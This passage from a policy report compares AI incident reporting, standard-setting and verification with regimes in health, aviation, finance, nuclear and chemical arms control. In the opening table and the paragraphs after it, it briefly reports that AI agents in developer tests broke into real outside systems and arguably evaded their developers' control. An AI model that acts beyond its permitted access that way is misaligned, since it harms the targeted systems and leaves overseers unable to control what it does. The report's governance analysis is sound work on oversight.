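| Was the harm serious, or could it have been? | Unclear: it depends on what the agents could reach | Unclear: the targets were real, but containment was quick | Probably: strangers could have installed the package |
| Was it unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes, although testers had allowed internet access and switched off some filters | Yes: the test was not meant to touch real systems |
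| Could it spread across borders? | Unclear: the platform has users worldwide, but the agents may have gone no further | Unclear: it depends on where the targets were | Yes: people in any country can use the repository |
| Could it lead to limits on trade or access? | Yes, once foreign media asked about it | Yes, once foreign media asked about it | Yes, once foreign media asked about it |

Under WHO's rule that two yes answers require notification, all three cases call for it, including the one that California's law missed. But in the first two cases, the second yes depends on publicity. An official who assessed the Hugging Face hack before anyone outside had heard of it would have had one clear yes and two doubtful answers. With Gomez and colleagues' criteria, the official could probably have decided sooner, because an agent that leaves its test limits and attacks another company has arguably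 evaded its developer's control.

"Spread" is the hardest term to apply to AI incidents. A virus spreads when it infects someone else. An AI incident could spread because an agent copies itself or moves to new targets, or because thousands of customers run the same model and it might behave the same way for them. If running the same model counts as spread, almost any serious flaw in a popular model is international from the first day, and governments would receive far more alarms than they could investigate. If only copying or movement counts, governments might not hear about a flaw until it had caused trouble in several countries.

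The word "unusual" becomes less useful over time. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, so a similar hack in 2027 might no longer seem unusual, even though it could be more dangerous than the first. A fixed list of events that always require a report would avoid this problem.

It is also unclear which government should have reported. The IHR give the main duty to the country where an event happens. The British institute ran its test in Britain, but an American company made the model, and the targets could have been elsewhere. The IHR partly address this problem by requiring a government that finds an imported case to tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. An AI rule could similarly require a report from any government that has evidence, whether the developer, the data centre or the victim is on its territory.

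Those governments would still need somewhere to send the report. The Network has no mandate to declare an emergency. The UN's scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face hack about two months afterwards, which is quick for a scientific assessment but far too slow for an alarm.

Anthropic and the British institute published their own failures, much as South Africa reported Omicron. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so people who compare incident counts may think the careful developer is more dangerous. An international body could reduce this penalty for reporting by keeping first reports confidential, as WHO does, and by offering something useful in return, such as technical help or warnings from other developers. It would also need outside sources, including victims and cloud providers, so that a company that stayed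 silent could expect to be found out.

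## Who writes international technical standards, and how do they become binding?

Governments cannot easily compare AI incidents unless they record them in the same way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have started work on a standard for incident reporting. Both are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, one per country, and neither can force anyone to follow its standards. But some voluntary standards become almost as binding as law because a treaty, a trade agreement or a regulator attaches consequences to them.

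### From a proposal to a vote

ISO and IEC write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42, which first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), 49 countries take part as full members, 26 observe, and more than 800 experts contribute. Over a third of the national bodies come from developing countries. The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat. China is a full member, so Chinese and American experts already draft AI texts together, which they cannot do in the Network. The liaison organisations that ISO lists, which include consumer groups, trade unions and the OECD, can comment on drafts but cannot vote.

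A standard goes through six stages, as ISO describes them:

1. **Proposal.** Countries on the committee vote on whether to start. A majority has to agree, and at least five countries have to nominate experts.
2. **Preparation.** A working group writes drafts. Its members act as independent experts, not as national delegates.
3. **Committee.** The participating countries comment, often on several drafts, until they reach consensus.
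4. **Enquiry.** All member countries can comment and vote over about three months.
5. **Approval.** Members vote yes or no on the final text over about two months.
6. **Publication.**

In the fourth and fifth stages, two-thirds of the participating countries must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. If all 49 full members of SC 42 voted yes or no and nobody else voted, 13 objections would block a text. No single country has a veto, unlike in the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

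An older ISO planning sheet allows three years for a normal standards project and two for an accelerated one. Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II* training material shows a route as short as nine months for a committee that starts with a nearly finished draft and skips some of the votes.

SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and was working on 61 more. In its long-term planning, one working group expected to identify possible projects on AI agents within 36 months. Another placed a "potential AGI related topic" five or more years away, in late 2030 at the earliest. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

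### Aviation, food and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, gets its authority from the Chicago Convention of 1944. Its 36-member council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that does not comply must tell ICAO how its practice differs, within 60 days if the council has changed an existing standard, and ICAO informs the other states. A state that gives no notice is treated as having accepted the standard.

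States comply mainly because they want their aircraft to fly abroad. Under the Convention, a country must recognise another's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, and can refuse them if not. ICAO also audits states, since some do not report where their rules differ from its standards. An AI treaty could similarly guarantee market access to models that a foreign regulator had certified to a common minimum standard. However, ICAO usually takes about two years to adopt a standard, and no AI body has comparable powers.

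Food standards gained force through trade law. WHO and the UN's food agency set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write voluntary standards. In 1995, the new World Trade Organization (WTO) made Codex the reference point for food safety. Under WTO rules, a national measure that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed lawful, while a government that wants stricter protection must justify it scientifically.

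The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the dispute that followed showed how far Codex standards bind governments. In July 1995, Codex members approved standards for several of these hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won in 1998, because the EU had not based it on an adequate risk assessment. The WTO's appeal judges also ruled that governments could depart from Codex standards if they had the evidence, so the standards are not strictly binding. But they matter enough for countries to fight over them. In 2012, Codex approved limits for ractopamine, another livestock drug, by 69 votes to 67.

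A separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade could do something similar for AI products. It requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. An SC 42 standard could therefore gain some legal force without a new treaty. But the agreement exists to keep trade open, so it would be more useful for challenging a strict national rule than for making a lax government regulate.

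Bank regulators set international standards without a treaty. The Basel Committee brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, its decisions have no legal force, but members promise to put them into domestic rules. The committee's 1988 accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk, so a bank with $100 billion in ordinary company loans needed $8 billion. More than 100 countries adopted the accord, although most had no seat on the committee, partly because investors and foreign regulators were wary of banks that did not meet it.

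The weakness of this arrangement is that regulators can wait for one another to act. In December 2017, the committee completed the reforms it began after the 2008 financial crisis and set a start date of January 2022. The EU began applying most of the final package in January 2025. Britain postponed its start to January 2027, citing uncertainty about what the United States would do.

The Basel model may be the easiest of the three to copy for frontier AI, because only a few countries would have to agree at first. However, most AI safety institutes lack the authority over developers that Basel Committee members have over banks.

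### The European presumption of conformity

Since 1985, the EU has often written broad safety requirements into law and left the technical details to standards bodies. According to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission requests a standard and a recognised European standards body drafts it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

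A company that follows a cited standard gets a *presumption of conformity*: authorities treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. It can comply another way, but then it has to prove that its method meets those requirements. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that these standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public is entitled to free access to them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

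The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. Under the standard, an organisation sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, and chooses safeguards from a list of 38, explaining any that it leaves out. It then audits itself and corrects what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify that it follows these steps. SC 42 has since published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on what those auditors must be able to do.

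A certificate shows how an organisation manages AI, not how a particular model behaves, so a government that wants to know whether a model is safe needs other evidence. The standard has no test for dangerous abilities and no pass mark. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, and its models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. The auditors may still have been right, because an organisation can follow its procedures and be surprised by a model.

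The European Commission also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 could not serve as the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found that the two texts have different aims and define risk differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore manage its own risks well and still neglect harm to other people.

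### Europe's first AI standard and the postponed law

High-risk systems under the AI Act include AI used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the European bodies CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021, was given the job of writing standards for these systems. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a Council of the EU timeline.

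In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. If a standard skips the vote, the experts will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A standard could therefore gain legal effect with a flaw that a consumer group had already pointed out.

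The first result was EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems that CEN and CENELEC approved in June 2026. It covers governance, documentation and control of an AI system throughout its life. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17 of the EU AI Act. The standard took effect for legal purposes on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was further behind and was still a draft for enquiry in May.

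By then the high-risk duties were due to start in August, and companies would have had to meet them without knowing how authorities would interpret them. The EU postponed these duties by 16 months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Act is now expected to take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The postponement showed the danger of making a law depend on standards that do not exist yet. It spared companies some wasted work, but people whom high-risk AI systems screen for jobs or investigate will wait longer for protection.

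### A faster text for frontier developers

These standards are for particular uses of AI, but most of the EU's rules for frontier developers are in a different part of the AI Act, on general-purpose models. Standards for those models would have come too late, so the EU used a code of practice instead. Independent experts, including Bengio, wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from about 1,000 participants.

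The legal duties behind this voluntary code became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code does not give a developer the full presumption of conformity that a cited standard would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

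That chapter applies to the most capable models and comes closer to testing them than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Developers must evaluate each model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and decide before release whether the risks are acceptable. But they largely set their own thresholds, so two companies could follow the code and reach different decisions about similar models.

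The code was written quickly, which left some of its interpretation for later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) came out on 28 October, more than a year after the code. It covers a single commitment, on who in a company is responsible for severe risks. The code requires developers to assign four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the people who manage them, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The report adds a checklist and priorities based partly on practice in other dangerous industries.

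### American and Chinese work on AI agents

The United States prefers voluntary standards led by industry. In 2023, NIST published a general framework for managing AI risks. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on the security of AI agents, how they prove their identity, and how they work with other software. The center also has agreements to test models from five large developers before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that an executive order of June 2026 gives NIST only a consultative role in a new scheme for early government access to frontier models. They add that it is unclear whether the scheme will use the center's tests.

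American companies have moved faster than official bodies on making agents compatible. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data, in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months. Each company gains when more tools work with its agents, so it has a reason to adopt a shared protocol voluntarily. Companies are less likely to adopt a safety standard as quickly, because it may slow them down while the benefits go mostly to others.

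China relies more on detailed standards that support regulation. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee published requirements for public services that generate text, images and other content. Testers ask a model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of questions it should answer. Regulators use the requirements when deciding whether a service can launch, so they work much like licence conditions even though they are nominally voluntary. A national standard based on them took effect in November 2025.

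Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, these requirements include tests of the model itself, but the tests mostly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, not whether a model can help design a weapon or escape human control. Developers can also write their own test questions, which makes the pass mark less demanding than it looks.

Chinese organisations often promote their methods through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose members are governments, and they have worked on agent standards there. Tanner and colleagues report that, at an ITU summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests for AI models internationally. American developers could therefore follow agent standards set by companies while Chinese developers follow standards set through the ITU, before SC 42 has finished its own.

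### Five to nine doublings

AI capabilities change quickly while standards bodies are writing standards for them. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months. Researchers usually measure this length by how long the task would take a skilled person. If a standard takes *t* months to write and the length doubles every *d* months, agents will be able to handle tasks 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long by the time the standard is ready.

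| Process | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest ISO route, or the EU code of practice | 9 | 1.3 to 2.3 | 2 to 5 times |
| Accelerated ISO project | 24 | 3.4 to 6 | 11 to 64 times |
| Normal ISO project | 36 | 5.1 to 9 | 35 to 512 times |
| EN 18286, from first request to legal effect | 41 | 5.9 to 10.3 | 58 to 1,200 times |
| Average the EU wants to reach | 48 | 6.9 to 12 | 116 to 4,100 times |

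If a committee starts work when AI agents can complete tasks that take a person one hour, then three years later agents could complete tasks that take a person between 35 and 512 hours, or about one week to three months of work. A test that was hard for agents at the start might be trivial by then, and the committee might not have considered what an agent could do when left alone for weeks.

The calculation assumes that the trend continues, and it covers only software tasks. Standards also do not necessarily become useless at the same rate. A rule about keeping records or reporting incidents could last through many doublings, while a list of hacking challenges would need replacing after one or two. Committees can also update their drafts as they work, though each major change can require another round of comments.

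### Ways to keep up, and what they cost

ISO can publish *technical specifications* and *publicly available specifications* before there is enough agreement for a full standard. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed something similar, which would let companies use interim results of standards work to show that they comply with the law (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). It also wants to clarify when it can issue *common specifications*, its fallback when standards are not ready. The proposals are meant to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, and still need approval from the European Parliament and member states. Interim texts save time partly by requiring less agreement, but companies may build their systems around a provisional text that later turns out to be wrong, and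 then resist changing it.

Committees can also write standards for processes, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286. A requirement to test a model before release and act on the results still applies when the tests change. But a company can follow every step and still release a harmful product. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that focusing on process tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome.

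Scheduled revision keeps technical content in the standard but replaces it regularly. ISO normally reviews standards every five years and technical specifications every three years, according to *ISO Standards lifecycle*, a guide by the consultancy Critical Catalyst. A standard that takes three years to write and stays unchanged for five could be based on eight-year-old knowledge by the time it is revised. If experts wrote a set of tests in nine months and replaced it every six months, the oldest knowledge in use would be 15 months old, or two to four doublings.

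Frequent revision requires constant work from experts, which large companies can afford more easily than charities or small countries can. Developers would also face changing requirements and might have to renew a certificate twice a year. To limit these burdens, a committee could keep the duties in a stable standard and put the tests in an annex that a smaller group updates. The Network's guidance on automated evaluation could supply some of the methods, but not the tests of agents, which the annex would need most. The smaller group would have considerable power, because changing a test can change which models pass.

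### Who sits on the committees

Companies already have most of the people and money for this work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online profiles and found 143 people who said they were involved in JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 worked for consultancies, together making up 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) came from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations.

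The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025. Two months earlier, it had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry experts were still the majority. The categories may explain some of the difference, because consultants could describe themselves as independent. Both people who advertise their committee work online and people who answer questionnaires may also be unrepresentative. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the official list shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

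Headcounts also don't fully measure companies' influence. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described seven people from seven countries who made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought groups with less money faced prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation, including the time it takes.

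The Commission argues in its defence that writing these standards takes detailed technical knowledge, much of it held in industry, and that companies are also the standards' main users. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own advisory groups, it would have to exclude companies that provide AI systems. The EU also funds groups that represent other interests. The consumer organisation ANEC gets about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, though these sums have to cover standards work on every subject. Such funding can help these groups take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC's experts worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, and an association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for it.

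The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encourages the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. The finding concerns how the Commission did its job, so it does not show that the committees are balanced.

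The researchers Yeung and Shaw argue that when digital standards provoke serious political disagreement, the Commission should write the rules itself, as common specifications, instead of leaving them to the committees (University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). This would make it clearer who is accountable, but the Commission would still need technical advice, much of it from the same companies.

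Frontier developers probably know more than anyone about how their models fail and which tests are practical, so a standards committee that excluded them would write worse tests. But knowing how to measure the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon does not qualify a company to decide how high a chance is acceptable. Governments could set that limit themselves and leave the measurement to a committee, provided they employ enough experts to notice when a test is too easy.

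## How do international bodies check whether states keep their word?

A government can accept an international standard and then fail to apply it, through neglect, lack of money or deceit. The cheapest way to check is to ask the government. Peer reviewers and auditors also ask for evidence, and inspectors take their own measurements. Methods that rely less on a government's own account tend to cost more, and they require the government to show outsiders more.

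### Health ministries mark their own work

Under the IHR, every state must report to WHO each year on how well it can detect and respond to disease threats. Officials answer a questionnaire with 35 indicators, on subjects such as laboratories and surveillance, and rate their country from one to five on each. In 2024, 99 per cent of the states concerned reported, according to The Independent Panel's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025). The panel, which reviewed the world's response to COVID-19, complains that monitoring still depends heavily on these self-assessments and that states face few or no consequences for failing to comply.

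Since 2016, countries have also been able to volunteer for a Joint External Evaluation (JEE). The country first scores itself. A team of foreign specialists then visits for about a week, questions officials and tours some facilities. The specialists can challenge flattering answers, but they and the government jointly agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each indicator. Only 19 countries held a JEE in 2024. At that rate, WHO would need about ten years to cover every state once, although it recommends a JEE every four or five years.

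WHO has since introduced a peer review, the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, modelled on the process in which governments question each other about human rights. It involves ministries other than health and is meant to get the attention of national leaders, who control the money. As of May 2025, The Independent Panel listed it among tools that countries had not properly tested or were not using at scale.

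### Did better scores mean fewer COVID-19 deaths?

Researchers tested the scores by comparing countries' COVID-19 outcomes with their JEE scores and with the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, and Johns Hopkins University published the index with a research partner in October 2019. It uses public information to score 195 countries. The index ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both went on to have high death rates.

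*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both measures with reported deaths per million people up to July 2020. The two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82 on a scale from −1 to 1. Countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths, with correlations of 0.31 for the index and 0.37 for the evaluation. These correlations should have been negative if good preparation saved lives. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores accounted for only about 10 and 14 per cent of the variation in death rates between countries.

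The result depends on the end date researchers choose. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, looked at the larger EU countries and Britain and also found a positive correlation early in the pandemic, of 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55. A useful index should show a negative correlation, but the sample was small, and by then wealthy countries with high scores had often been able to buy vaccines first.

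Reported COVID-19 deaths are also a poor measure, because countries that test more people find more of them. Countries with high preparedness scores also tend to have older populations and more international travellers. In a 2023 study of 183 countries, Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom worked for NTI, tried to correct for under-reporting and age, and found that better-prepared countries had lower excess mortality. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, which also adjusted for age, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection rates, but found fewer infections in countries where people trusted the government and each other.

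The JEE looks more useful for familiar diseases. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found that scores from 96 countries did little to predict COVID-19 deaths, but that countries with higher scores had lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* that earlier research had found the same pattern for communicable diseases. Wealth could explain some of this pattern. Most likely, the scores measure whether a country has laboratories and trained staff, which help every year, but not whether its leaders will act quickly on bad news or whether people will follow their advice.

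### ICAO's auditors want proof

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, has audited states since 1999. An audit examines the government's aviation authority, not individual airlines. It works roughly as follows:

1. ICAO chooses which states to audit, based on past results, the amount of air traffic and progress in fixing known problems.
2. The state answers a standard set of questions online and uploads supporting documents.
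3. Auditors visit, interview officials and examine records, for example to see whether the state's own inspectors have had the required training.
4. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that the state meets a requirement, they mark that question "not satisfactory".
5. The state draws up a plan to correct the problem, and ICAO checks the evidence, on site if necessary, before it changes the mark.

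The fourth step puts the burden of proof on the state. The state's score is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply to it. The 2020 edition had 790 questions. If 700 applied to a country and it answered 490 satisfactorily, it would score 70 per cent, and fixing the problems found on another 35 would raise its score to 75 per cent. The overall score gives every question equal weight, so ICAO also calculates a separate score for questions with a large effect on safety.

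Anyone can look up a state's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. The average score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. States averaged 78 per cent on having aviation laws but 57 per cent on resolving safety problems they had found. Between successive audits, 50 states improved by an average of 21 points, while 39 dropped by an average of 15.

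Evidence that the audits prevent crashes is weaker. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* quotes an ICAO document from around 2011 which found that audit scores correlated with accident rates, but richer countries can probably afford both better regulators and newer aircraft. ICAO's latest report compares fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 to later traffic. Actual accidents fell well below the projection, but the projection leaves out later improvements in aircraft and training, and ICAO credits technology and other safety measures along with the audits.

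### Officials who grade each other's countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, has officials from other governments assess each country. More than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its 40 recommendations and undergo these *mutual evaluations*, many of them through regional bodies.

When the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates a country's controls on money laundering, a team of financial regulators, lawyers and police first reads the country's laws and gives it one of four grades on each FATF recommendation. The team then visits for two weeks or more to judge whether the laws work, grading 11 outcomes such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and whether the state confiscates their profits. The country can dispute the draft report, but FATF's members debate and adopt the final version, then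 publish it. A bad report can put the country on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of it.

Like ICAO, FATF has found that governments are better at passing laws than at applying them. It could find this only because it checks results as well as legal texts. In 2022 it reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, while results in practice lagged well behind.

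Peer reviewers know the work and cost the organisation little, because their own governments pay their salaries. But an official whose own country will be reviewed next has a reason to be lenient. The reviews are also slow. The Financial Action Task Force took about a decade to complete its previous round and has planned the current one on a six-year cycle, in which time a frontier AI developer would release many models.

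### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

IAEA inspectors do not have to accept a government's figures, because they can weigh and measure nuclear material themselves. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member except China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The state first declares what it has and where, describes the design of its facilities, and then reports every significant change. Each plant balances its books at regular intervals:

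*U* = *B* + *R* − *S* − *E*

Here *B* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *R* is what the plant received or produced, *S* is what it shipped or used up, *E* is the stock that staff measure at the end, and *U* is the material unaccounted for. Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg, and staff measure 247 kg at the end. Then *U* is 3 kg. This looks reassuring because it is below 8 kg, the amount from which the IAEA assumes someone might be able to make a bomb.

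No plant can measure plutonium perfectly. If the typical error in the calculation is 5 kg, someone could take 8 kg and the calculation could still show only 3 kg missing. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the plant would have to reduce its typical error to about 2.4 kg. That is difficult for a large plant, which is one reason inspectors do not rely on accounting alone.

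Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. An inspector measures a container's contents and closes it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. If the seal is intact at the next visit, inspectors usually don't need to measure the contents again. Cameras record whether anyone has moved material. In 2025, the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency also carried out nearly 3,000 verification activities in the field.

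The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) focuses its checks on the quickest routes to a nuclear bomb. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how analysts estimate the time a state would need to complete each possible route, such as diverting declared plutonium or building a secret enrichment plant. They class routes of two years or less as near term and those of five years or more as long term. Shorter routes, and those that use more sensitive material, get more frequent and thorough checks.

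Safeguards cost the IAEA's regular budget more than €150 million a year, or over €50,000 per field activity, though the money also pays for laboratories and analysts. The budget depends on states paying their share, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts unpaid contributions to the agency's whole regular budget for 2025 at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the total.

### Looking for what a state has not declared

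Iraq had declared nuclear material and accepted inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors found a secret weapons programme alongside its declared work. South Africa then revealed that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and North Korea refused to cooperate over gaps in its declarations. NTI traces the 1997 Model Additional Protocol to these three cases.

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report on its uranium mines, relevant research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect microscopic particles, which may show that someone enriched uranium there years earlier.

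The extra access lets the IAEA reach a stronger conclusion. For a state with only the basic agreement, it can conclude at most that *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. With the Protocol, it may also be able to conclude that it found no sign of undeclared material. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the IAEA reached the stronger conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted both agreements. By mid-2025, 47 states with safeguards had not brought a Protocol into force.

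Some states with little or no nuclear material are still under an old simplified agreement that suspends most inspections. For 2024, the IAEA drew no conclusion about 15 such states. Inspectors also need physical access. In June, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February.

The treaty allows five states to keep nuclear weapons. These states volunteer facilities for safeguards, and the IAEA inspects only some of those facilities and does not check the weapons. An AI agreement that copied this exemption for the leading powers would leave out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based.

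### Chemical plants, and a right nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, required all 193 members, without exception, to declare any chemical weapons they had and destroy them with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) present. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes in total, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

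Inspectors also visit ordinary factories, because many chemicals have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient in some inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. The treaty sorts such chemicals into three lists, with the tightest limits on those that have few peaceful uses. Companies report their production to their governments, which pass the figures to the OPCW. In a normal year, the OPCW carries out about 240 industrial inspections to check that plants match their declarations.

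If one member suspects another of cheating, it can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site on the other's territory. The OPCW's executive council can block the inspection within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site. This could give a violator five days to remove evidence, although traces of some chemicals last much longer.

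No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government might fear being wrong in public, revealing how its spies found a suspected site or facing a similar demand in return. Routine inspections have not made up for the lack of challenge inspections. Syria declared 27 chemical weapons sites after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. After the fall of the Assad government, *The New York Times* reported in April 2025 that the OPCW suspected there were more than 100 sites.

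### The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectorate. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on topics including high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks, but according to The Independent Panel, fewer than half have done so in any year. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

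Biological materials are much harder to account for than plutonium. A laboratory can destroy a stock of bacteria before a visit and grow it again from one vial, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. In the 1990s, negotiators drafted a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats.

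Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists seven subjects for the group, from scientific developments to compliance. The group made progress in August 2026 on a new body to follow science and technology, but remained divided over transfer controls. Some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to block exports that could help someone make weapons.

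By the end of that session, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure may overstate their progress, since negotiators usually leave the hardest passages until last. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". At the start of December the group had one session left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session* (2026). Agreement on the text would still not create an inspectorate. The draft section on verification sets out what future talks might cover, and a conference in 2027 will consider the group's recommendations.

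### Staff, entry and secrets

| System | What it counts | How outsiders get in | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEE | Health capacities, graded 1 to 5 | By invitation | Visiting specialists |
| ICAO audit | Satisfactory answers to set questions | Under an agreement with each state | ICAO's auditors, some on loan from governments |
| FATF evaluation | Laws, and results such as convictions | As a condition of membership | Officials from other countries |
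| IAEA safeguards | Kilograms of nuclear material | By legal right, within agreed limits | Its own inspectors |
| OPCW inspection | Tonnes of weapons and listed chemicals | By legal right | Its own inspectors |
| Biological weapons treaty | Nothing agreed | No right of entry | Nobody |

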